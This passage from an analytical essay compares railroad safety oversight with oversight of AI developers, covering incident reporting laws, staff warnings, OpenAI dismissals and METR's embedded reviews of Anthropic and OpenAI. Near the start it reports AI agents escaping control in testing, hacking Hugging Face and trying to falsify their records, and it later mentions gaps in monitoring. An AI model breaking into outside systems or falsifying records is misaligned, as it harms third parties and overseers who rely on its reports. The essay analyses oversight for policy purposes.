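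OpenAI responded that California had singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Other developers have had similar incidents. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). These incidents make it less likely that OpenAI is unusually careless, but they aren't evidence against cost pressure as a cause, because all of these companies compete with each other.

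### What developers have to report

Railroads must report any contact between a train and a road user at a crossing, however slight. AI developers' reporting duties begin at a much higher level of harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and EU law requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay".

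It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53. No injuries were reported, and although the agents tried to falsify their records, this happened during a hacking test. The warnings in May and June almost certainly didn't qualify. A regulator that relied on incident reports under SB 53 would therefore miss most precursors.

Much of what outsiders know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from investigations. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, notified the organizations affected and created a framework for disclosing more cases.

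The number 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident. One company might count 700 agents attacking Hugging Face as one incident and another as 700. A company that watches its models more closely will find more incidents and may look worse for it. California's attorney general cited the 80 incidents against OpenAI, which could lead other developers to look less carefully or disclose less. METR wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

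### Incidents per hour of agent activity

Railroads report how many miles their trains travel and how many hours their employees work, so a regulator can calculate accident rates. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be hours of activity, which developers don't regularly publish. Without that figure, a regulator couldn't tell from even a complete list of incidents whether an AI developer was becoming more dangerous.

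METR's report includes a rough figure for the share of agents that used the message board in one set of tests. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the tests that began on July 8. If that means 20,000 to 90,000, about 1 to 6 percent of them used the board. The share was probably much higher among agents with impossible tasks, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software its customers use.

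The table uses a hypothetical developer to show why the hours matter. The developer's monitors find every incident in the activity they cover, and it has no other way to find incidents.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 10 | 40 |
| Hours of agent activity | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share of activity monitored | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents found per million hours | 10 | 10 |
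| Incidents found per million monitored hours | 50 | 12.5 |

If the monitored activity was typical of the rest, there were about 50 incidents in each year, and the rate per hour fell by three-quarters. It would therefore be misleading for a newspaper to report that incidents had quadrupled, or for the developer to reply that the rate hadn't changed.

A falling incident rate doesn't necessarily protect outsiders, however. If this developer ran its agents for 40 million hours in the third year and the rate stayed the same as in the second, it would have about 500 incidents. An outsider such as Hugging Face would care more about that total than about the rate.

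## Warnings from staff

The employees who carry out a company's safety checks are usually the first to know when the company cuts those checks back. A carman knows how long the foreman allows for inspecting each railcar, and a tester knows how many days the team had to test a new model. Accident databases include neither fact. Staff can therefore warn outsiders that checks are weakening long before the accident figures change, but they also complain about things that never hurt anyone.

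In a typical warning, staff say that the company has weakened a check and that people will get hurt as a result. They are good witnesses to the change because they saw it happen. They know much less about the harm, which depends on how often faults occur and what else would catch them. Before the East Palestine derailment, for example, railroad unions had warned of rushed inspections, and FRA's timings later supported that claim. It is less clear whether the unions were right about the danger. The NTSB did not establish that an inspection would have caught the failed bearing and, according to Funk, FRA was not ready to call the railroads' operating model unsafe.

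### Complaints about railroads

Railroad employees can complain directly to FRA. Under its manual, inspectors must investigate alleged violations and write a report on what they find. According to GAO, FRA received nearly 200 complaints about operating practices in 2020, 500 in 2021 and nearly 400 by July 2022. At that pace, the 2022 total would have been close to 700, more than three times the 2020 total.

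Conditions probably got worse. Railroad representatives, employees and inspectors all told GAO that railroads were struggling to keep staff because of working conditions and heavier workloads, and the railroads had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. But the danger almost certainly didn't triple in two years. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual starting point, and unions had a reason to publicize bad conditions because they were negotiating new contracts with the railroads during this period.

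The number of complaints that inspectors confirmed would be a better measure than the total. Suppose inspectors confirmed 40 percent of 200 complaints in one year and 16 percent of 500 in the next. They would have confirmed 80 in both years, so the increase in complaints would reflect only a greater willingness to complain. If the share had stayed at 40 percent, they would have confirmed 200 in the second year, which would be much more worrying. FRA should be able to count the confirmed complaints from its inspectors' reports.

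Complaints can also skew where inspectors spend their time. FRA officials and inspectors told GAO that investigating complaints may leave less time for inspections elsewhere. Complaints from a yard where employees speak freely could therefore draw inspectors away from a more dangerous yard where employees are too frightened to complain.

Some of the warnings employees gave GAO were specific enough to test. On a conventional freight train, the signal to brake travels from car to car, so the cars at the back keep pushing against those already braking. Employees said this could contribute to derailments on longer trains. By July 2022, FRA had finished testing the brakes of a very long stationary train and planned to test a moving one the next year. The later finding that longer trains derail more often fits this warning, although it doesn't show that brakes are the reason.

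### Retaliation and close calls

Reporting a defect can delay a train, which managers who have to keep trains moving may resent. Railroads have a long history of retaliating against workers who report too many safety concerns, according to ABC News' *Railroad BNSF stresses safety but is still held back*. An FRA review of BNSF, described in the article, found that front-line workers were often uncomfortable reporting problems because they feared discipline. BNSF's leaders consistently stressed safety, but some lower-level managers still prioritized keeping trains moving. In 2013, BNSF had agreed with OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to change several policies that could discourage workers from reporting injuries. One of them, which BNSF had already dropped, assigned points to employees who got hurt.

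The Confidential Close Call Reporting System is meant to make it safer for railroad employees to report mistakes they make and near misses they see. Employees send their reports to NASA, which has no power over railroads. NASA removes identifying details, then passes each report to a team of railroad, union and FRA representatives, who look for causes and suggest fixes. A railroad that joins agrees not to discipline employees for the events they report, and FRA agrees not to penalize them. The protection generally excludes deliberate violations and events that caused a reportable accident.

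All the major railroads promised to join after East Palestine. By the time of the BNSF review, only BNSF and Norfolk Southern had announced pilots, both limited. FRA praised BNSF's pilot, which covered its dispatchers, but said that every rail worker needed access.

It is uncertain how much the system reduces accidents. FRA argues that reports let railroads fix a problem before it recurs, which is plausible but isn't a measurement. Railroads choose whether to join, so the ones that do may already be safer than the rest. The number of reports should rise when employees start to trust the system, even if the work is becoming safer. A pilot program for dispatchers can't show whether carmen would report more defects if they had the same protection.

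### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," according to The Verge Today. Outsiders can't easily check a statement about culture. But Leike also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, which a company can check in its own records. Fortune's unnamed sources supported this complaint, but they may have been his colleagues and therefore not independent of him.

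That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than a year's salary. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been there. The company then released former employees from the agreements. Outsiders could settle most of this dispute by reading the documents. The agreements also meant that former employees' earlier silence was poor evidence that they had been satisfied with OpenAI's safety work.

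In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). They asked companies to accept open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable (The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024)).

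Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail does weaken the letter as evidence, but the signers said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and they were asking for permission to give the details. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators later asked OpenAI whether it follows the practices its code of conduct requires of suppliers, which include strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers.

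### Leaving and speaking out in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that a race can push even a responsible company to go faster because others may cut corners. A year after this general warning, he made a much more useful criticism by comparing OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex with the wording of its safety framework, which anyone could read.

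In 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent experts wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). They called the plan a "palpable threat" to OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). They were concerned about who would control the company, a question the two officials could examine in legal documents. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October, in which the nonprofit kept formal control.

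The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" was unusual because company leaders also signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Employees therefore risked little by signing, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would criticize their own company. The petition didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and Nolan describes its wording as careful and slightly vague. Some signers were blunter as individuals, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

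Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

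Coxon's argument was narrower than that quotation suggests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he didn't claim the safety work at either company was fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. This is close to the reasoning in race models. But his reported complaint doesn't identify a test Anthropic shortened or a safeguard it dropped, so it adds little to the evidence for drift.

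The reply from inside Anthropic was more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Nobody can check the 10 percent figure, which is a personal estimate. But the head of the team should know whether a plan exists, and Hubinger had strong professional reasons to describe the work more favorably. Still, the lack of a plan for an unsolved research problem doesn't show that Anthropic neglected its safety procedures.

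Four days after the resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's view that slowing down for a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The chief executive and the researcher who quit agreed about much of the danger and disagreed mainly about whether to keep building in the meantime. Some politicians objected to the warnings themselves. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*). There is some reason to be suspicious of such warnings from executives, because saying that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous also advertises it. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which makes that motive less likely in his case.

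### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said that all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations.

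The three researchers replied with a four-page letter on October 8, and each gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
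- Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a news site. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but OpenAI didn't disclose what each of them had done.

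Parts of both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have objected to how Korbak shared information rather than to his views on safety, and he may have believed his job required him to share it. The timing is a reason for suspicion but not much more. In early September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had cited reports that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the break-in, so relations with outside investigators were already sensitive.

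Several of the disputed facts should have left records. Wang's request to the IT staff would have a date, and OpenAI and METR would both have copies of what Korbak sent. An outsider with access to those messages and the rules Korbak had been given could probably tell whether he broke them. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. But while it does, its remaining staff have to guess what the three did wrong, and a cautious employee might tell outside evaluators less. The letter warned that the dismissals were having this kind of effect, and that OpenAI might use them to justify giving auditors less access. Outsiders can check the prediction about access against what OpenAI later allows.

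### Which claims can be checked

| Warning | Claim that someone could check | General alarm | Stated complaint about cost or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | His team was short of computing power | Products had taken priority over safety | Products came first, and resources were scarce |
| "Right to Warn," June 2024 | Confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking | Companies avoid effective oversight | Financial incentives, but no particular cut |
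| Adler, January 2025 | None about a particular procedure | The pace of development is terrifying | Speed |
| Letter on OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | The plan would weaken the nonprofit's control | OpenAI's mission is under threat | Profit, rather than cost or speed |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | The world lacks tools for a coordinated slowdown | AI may build its successors faster than people can understand them | Speed, because of competition |
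| Coxon, September 2026 | None about a particular procedure | The companies are gambling with lives | Speed, because of competition |
| Dismissed researchers, October 2026 | The reasons OpenAI gave each of them | The firings frighten other staff | Corporate interests, but neither cost nor speed |

Competition and profit come up in most of these warnings, but only Leike's complaint about computing power identifies a specific resource that safety staff lacked. The anonymous testers who said that OpenAI had cut their testing time from months to days gave more useful detail than most of the people who signed their names. Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal may keep named employees from being specific. As a result, outsiders can check little of what named sources say and can't examine the motives of the anonymous sources who give details.

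### Who speaks and who stays silent

Unions that warn about safety also have an interest in protecting their members' jobs. A rule that only carmen may inspect railcars would keep carmen employed whether or not it prevented accidents, and unions warned about automated track inspection while railroads were seeking to replace some of the union members' work. This interest is a good reason to check a union's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Railroads also have a financial interest, since they profit from shorter inspections.

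Staff who think an AI developer is reckless are more likely to resign, while those who think it is careful, or that they can do more good inside, tend to stay. Those who stay may also own shares that will lose value if the public loses confidence in the company, which gives them a strong reason to be discreet just before a stock market listing. Interviews with former staff will therefore tend to exaggerate the problems, and interviews with current staff to understate them.

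A large company will also have some employees who quit in alarm, however careful it is. If it has 5,000 employees and one in 2,000 quits with a public warning each year, the chance of at least one such warning in a year is about 92 percent (1 − 0.9995^5000). A single such resignation at a company that size therefore means very little unless the person says something specific. A sudden increase would mean more, provided the people who left hadn't simply encouraged each other.

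Silence is just as hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has secretly dropped an important check, and that nobody makes this accusation falsely. If employees who knew about it would speak up within a year 60 percent of the time, a year of silence would lower the chance to about 9 percent. If fear meant that they spoke up only 10 percent of the time, it would fall only to about 18 percent. A company that punishes people who speak up therefore makes its own clean record less believable. This should give careful companies an incentive to protect whistleblowers, since they gain the most if people believe their staff's silence.

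### What the law protects

Federal law forbids railroads from punishing employees for reporting hazards or injuries in good faith. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to OSHA, which can order the railroad to reinstate the employee with back pay. This remedy comes only after the retaliation, and the employee may spend years without the job while the railroad appeals. The close-call system helps prevent retaliation, because a manager who doesn't know who made a report can't punish that person for it.

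For AI developers, the most relevant protection is in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

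The law has some large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who told METR about a serious danger might have less protection than one who told the attorney general. Many precursors would also be too minor to count as a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

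California's general whistleblower law is wider in one respect, since it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. That includes reports that one of the largest developers has broken its published framework, because SB 53 requires those developers to follow their frameworks. The general law doesn't protect an employee who objects to a risky but legal decision. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of dangers that break no existing law.

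The planned stock market listings should add some protection. Staff at listed companies have federal protection when they report that the company has misled its shareholders, and Anthropic's prospectus now contains many statements about safety. An employee who knew that one of them was false would have legal grounds to report it that do not depend on AI law. Securities rules also say that no company, listed or not, may stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

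The speaker of the New York City Council also urged AI whistleblowers to testify as the council considered a package of AI safety bills, and Coxon agreed to appear (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). A public hearing suits someone who has already left the industry, but it's a poor channel for an employee who wants to report a skipped test and keep working.

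### What makes a warning informative

A warning is stronger evidence when several people with different interests report the same thing. The claim that railroads rush inspections meets this standard, because it rests on the union's account, FRA's timings and the railroads' own documents. The independence of the sources matters more than the number of names. More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier," but they all endorsed one text that OpenAI had helped write, so it is closer to a joint statement than to 1,200 separate warnings.

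Specific facts make a warning more useful because others can check them. An inspector with a stopwatch can refute the claim that managers allow one minute per car, but not the claim that safety has taken a back seat. In a useful warning, staff at an AI developer would say which test the company shortened, on which model, who decided to shorten it and what reason they gave. The reason is especially important for judging cost pressure, but a tester may know that a test lasted three days instead of ten without knowing whether the cause was a rival's release, a shortage of computing power or a better method.

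When a company's reply is on record, outsiders can see what the company disputes. When Norfolk Southern answered questions about inspection times, it confirmed that it had a one-minute guideline, so people could then argue about whether a minute was enough. OpenAI's statements about the three dismissals are much less helpful because they deny a motive without describing the conduct.

A company's reply to a warning can also be wrong, which is a good reason to record it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that he was right. His claim could be checked because it named a product, a country and a missing approval.

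## Inspections and assessments by outsiders

Employees who speak up are rarely typical of the workforce, and most of them know little about what happens outside their own yard or team. An outside assessor can put the same questions to hundreds of people, compare their answers with what managers say, and inspect the equipment. FRA did this at three large railroads after the East Palestine derailment. Outsiders have also begun to examine AI developers from the inside, but only with the companies' consent.

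### How FRA assessed safety culture

FRA assessed Norfolk Southern in spring 2023, BNSF in late 2023 and CSX in early 2024, spending about 60 days on each. It wanted to judge their safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with other goals. Its staff interviewed employees, managers and union officials, and its inspectors checked track, equipment, signals and operating practices. It also reviewed how each railroad had responded to FRA's earlier safety advice.

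Inspectors visited yards in every state where CSX operates and completed 923 short interviews, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *CSX Transportation Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2025). Employees and managers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). FRA staff also held longer interviews with 51 CSX leaders and 12 union leaders. The agency then used its judgment to combine this evidence and place the railroad at one of five levels, which from lowest to highest are emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving. A company at the lowest level mostly reacts to accidents and tries to meet minimum requirements, while one at the highest keeps looking for ways to improve.

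The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rated ten elements of safety culture separately. The table compares the agency's ratings for CSX with those in its *Norfolk Southern Safety Assessment* (2023).

| Element | Norfolk Southern, 2023 | CSX, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are committed to safety | Managing to involving | Involving |
| The railroad keeps learning | Emerging to managing | Involving |
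| Safety comes before competing demands | Managing | Managing |
| Reporting and accountability are clear | Emerging | Managing |
| The work environment is safety conscious | Involving to cooperating | Involving |
| Employees feel responsible for safety | Involving | Involving |
| Communication is open and effective | Emerging to managing | Involving |
| Employees and the railroad trust each other | Emerging | Managing |
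| The railroad responds fairly to concerns | Emerging | Managing |
| Training and resources support safety | Involving | Emerging |
| Overall | Involving | Involving |

FRA rated both railroads higher overall than on most of the separate elements. If emerging counts as 1, managing as 2 and so on, Norfolk Southern averages 2.0 and CSX 2.4, so both are closer to managing than to involving. FRA didn't use an average, but a reader who saw only the overall ratings would think the two railroads were equally good.

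BNSF did best of the three railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration's *BNSF Railway Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2024) found that it was moving from the "involving" stage to the "cooperating" stage, although trust, fairness and training still needed work. Several employees who had worked for other railroads said BNSF was the safest. BNSF was also the only one without PSR, and it had cut far fewer jobs. This is what one would expect if PSR had damaged safety culture, but three railroads are too few to establish that it did.

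### Signs of cost pressure at CSX

The element most directly related to cost pressure is whether safety comes before competing demands. CSX managers rated it 4.36 out of 5, while train and yard crews rated it 3.11. Some employees said safety came first only until it interfered with production. About half of the union leaders thought the company's work expectations were unrealistic, and several employees worried about maintaining safety with fewer staff.

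About 15 percent of the employees who added comments told FRA that CSX had abolished its safety committee four or five years earlier, when it was already using PSR. FRA also learned that some road foremen were each responsible for 200 engineers, even though CSX had hired more foremen during its safety recovery. Cost cutting could well have these effects. But FRA had no comparable ratings from before PSR, so it couldn't tell how much the culture had changed.

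Employees said that discipline had more recently become fairer under Joseph Hinrichs, then the chief executive, and relied more on coaching than on punishment. FRA thought CSX was heading towards the cooperating level and would probably do better in another assessment six to twelve months later. But about a quarter of the union leaders said that commitment to safety still varied between local managers.

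FRA interviewed people at places its inspectors were already visiting, so the sample was not random. About 10 percent of those asked refused, and some of them said they feared retaliation. If the most frightened employees stayed silent, the ratings are probably too high.

The assessments also began only after a disaster, and FRA called each one a "snapshot." Norfolk Southern's managers, for example, may have been more careful than usual so soon after East Palestine, but FRA still found that the company often aimed only to meet minimum standards.

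In a later letter to Norfolk Southern, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) praised the railroad's progress, which included joining a close-call reporting pilot. The agency also mentioned reports of investor activism and warned that any "backsliding" after a change in leadership would probably attract renewed attention. Nine months later, soon after appointing a new chief executive, the railroad introduced its one-minute inspection rule. A second assessment could have examined whether that was backsliding. The accident figures show no sign of backsliding. Norfolk Southern said in late 2025 that its train accident rate was down 28 percent for the year and its injury rate was down 8 percent, according to AJC's *Norfolk Southern got safer after Ohio crash. Unions warn of merger risk* (2025).

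### The suspended assessment of Union Pacific

FRA was already worried about Union Pacific before it tried to assess the railroad's culture. FreightWaves' *Union Pacific expects to respond quickly to safety concerns raised by FRA* reports that FRA inspectors had found many defects in freight cars and locomotives, and that the agency's administrator had asked whether recent furloughs had affected safety. The company replied that it would never compromise on safety. In February 2024, the administrator wrote to Union Pacific's chief executive about what the Surface Transportation Board (2024), which regulates the railroads' business, described as "prioritization of cost-cutting above safety."

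The assessment began that April, and FRA stopped it about two weeks later. *FRA halts safety culture assessment of Union Pacific, citing coaching of workers* (Lassen, 2024) reports that FRA found the railroad had coached employees to give particular answers and had told some to report any approach by FRA to a supervisor. Other employees were reluctant to talk because they feared retaliation. Union Pacific said one employee had made a mistake while trying to prepare colleagues, and it apologized for any confusion.

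Senator Maria Cantwell doubted that explanation because the coaching had reached employees in 23 states. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), she also pointed out that Union Pacific had the highest derailment rate of any Class I railroad, 30 percent above the next highest. The company's account is possible, since one manager's message could have reached all 23 states, but it doesn't explain why employees feared retaliation.

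Because of the suspension, the railroad with the highest derailment rate went without a rating. FRA was right not to publish ratings based on coached answers, but a company that expects a poor rating could learn from this that it can avoid one by interfering with the assessment.

FRA at first expected to restart the audit in late 2024 or early 2025, according to Reuters' *Union Pacific railway interfered in federal safety audit, agency says*. In January 2025, FRA wrote that it might resume the audit that year. In November 2025, the company told AJC that FRA had been about to restart it when the federal government shut down. FRA does not seem to have restarted it since.

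Union Pacific hired an outside firm to help with its own assessment. Union Pacific (2025) reports that it surveyed more than 27,000 employees and responded with better training for new hires, among other changes. If most of those employees replied, the survey was much larger than FRA's at CSX. But the company summarized the results itself and published no ratings, so outsiders can't compare Union Pacific with the other railroads.

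Union Pacific now wants to merge with Norfolk Southern. In its account of Union Pacific's culture, the two companies' *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) describes this internal survey but leaves out FRA's suspended assessment. It also reports that derailments per train-mile fell by 20 percent in 2024 and by a similar amount in 2025. Union Pacific may have become safer, but nobody outside the company has established whether its employees can now speak freely.

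### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2026, it published a review of the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

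The three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples that appeared only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. Such a right can make reviewers timid even if the company never uses it, though these reviewers don't seem to have held back much.

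METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer has most reason to be lenient with itself on this kind of judgment, because crossing a threshold can bring extra duties. METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule the company.

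Greater access also led to more redaction. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing research secrets could intensify the race, but it means that competition limits what the public can check. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important gaps, so readers know what they have to take on trust.

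### Embedded assessors and promised auditors

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six from METR access similar to its own employees'. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. It also uses other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture, which get less access and less freedom to publish.

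OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), says they publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In October, METR had reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents internally.

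Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss the examiners its regulator sends. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

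These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has published findings that Anthropic had little reason to welcome. Social ties could make METR more lenient in ways readers can't see, and they may also help it understand how the company works. A second team without such ties could check some of METR's judgments.

A commercial auditor may have stronger reasons to be lenient. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what standards they have to meet. If they can also replace an auditor whose findings they dislike, the auditors will face much the same pressure to be lenient as New York's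 emissions garages.

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute can grade AI companies without their permission. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

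None of the three failing companies had answered the survey. Companies with poor practices may be less willing to answer, or reviewers may give low marks when they have little information, so the grades partly measure how much companies disclose. Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, and said customers can add their own safety controls to such models.

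The index is also a poor measure of drift, because a company can climb in the ranking while its standards fall, as long as its rivals do worse. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, although the reviewers faulted it for retreating from its commitment to pause. And reviewers who work from public documents could not have seen the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

### Legal power and goodwill

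| | FRA's assessments | Embedded assessors at AI developers | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can enforce regulations, but its advice on culture is not binding | None; they depend on an agreement | None |
| Access to staff | Inspectors choose whom to approach, and employees can refuse | The developer decides how much access to give | A survey that companies can ignore |
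| Freedom to publish | FRA publishes its own report | The developer can redact, and OpenAI can ask for delays | Free to publish, but sees little that is not public |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR takes donations; hired auditors would depend on fees | The institute |
| Repetition | Planned as a baseline, but no second round so far | METR has reviewed at least two Anthropic reports | New editions of the index |

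FRA has the stronger legal position but achieves less with it than one might expect. Its recommendations on safety culture have no legal force, and Union Pacific's employees didn't speak freely even though FRA can fine the railroad. FRA planned to assess every Class I railroad by the end of 2024, then moved the date to 2025. METR, which has no legal power, has gone back to Anthropic sooner than FRA has gone back to any of the three railroads.

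But METR can return only while the developer wants it to. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this dependence caused problems such as short testing periods. The dismissal of Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact with METR, could also make employees more guarded with assessors. A law guaranteeing access would reduce this dependence, but the Union Pacific case suggests that it should also punish companies for coaching or threatening staff.

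### Telling drift from a low standard

One assessment can't show whether a company has always been mediocre or used to be good. CSX's "managing" rating for putting safety before competing demands fits either history. Employees with more than 31 years of railroad experience gave CSX 2.95 out of 5 on that question, while those with less than a year gave it 4.32. Veterans may remember when the company was better, and newcomers may accept current practice as normal because they have seen nothing else, as Vaughan's theory would predict. But people may also just become more cynical with age, and FRA found similar patterns at other railroads.

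A second survey would help only if it covered similar people. On that question, track workers at CSX averaged 3.8 and train and yard crews averaged 3.11. If the first survey had equal numbers of each and the second had 70 percent train and yard crews, the overall average would fall from 3.46 to 3.32 even if nobody changed their answer. FRA would have to choose yards at random, keep the mix of jobs the same and ask the same questions. To improve its materials, it changed them between railroads, which is sensible for a new method but makes the results harder to compare.

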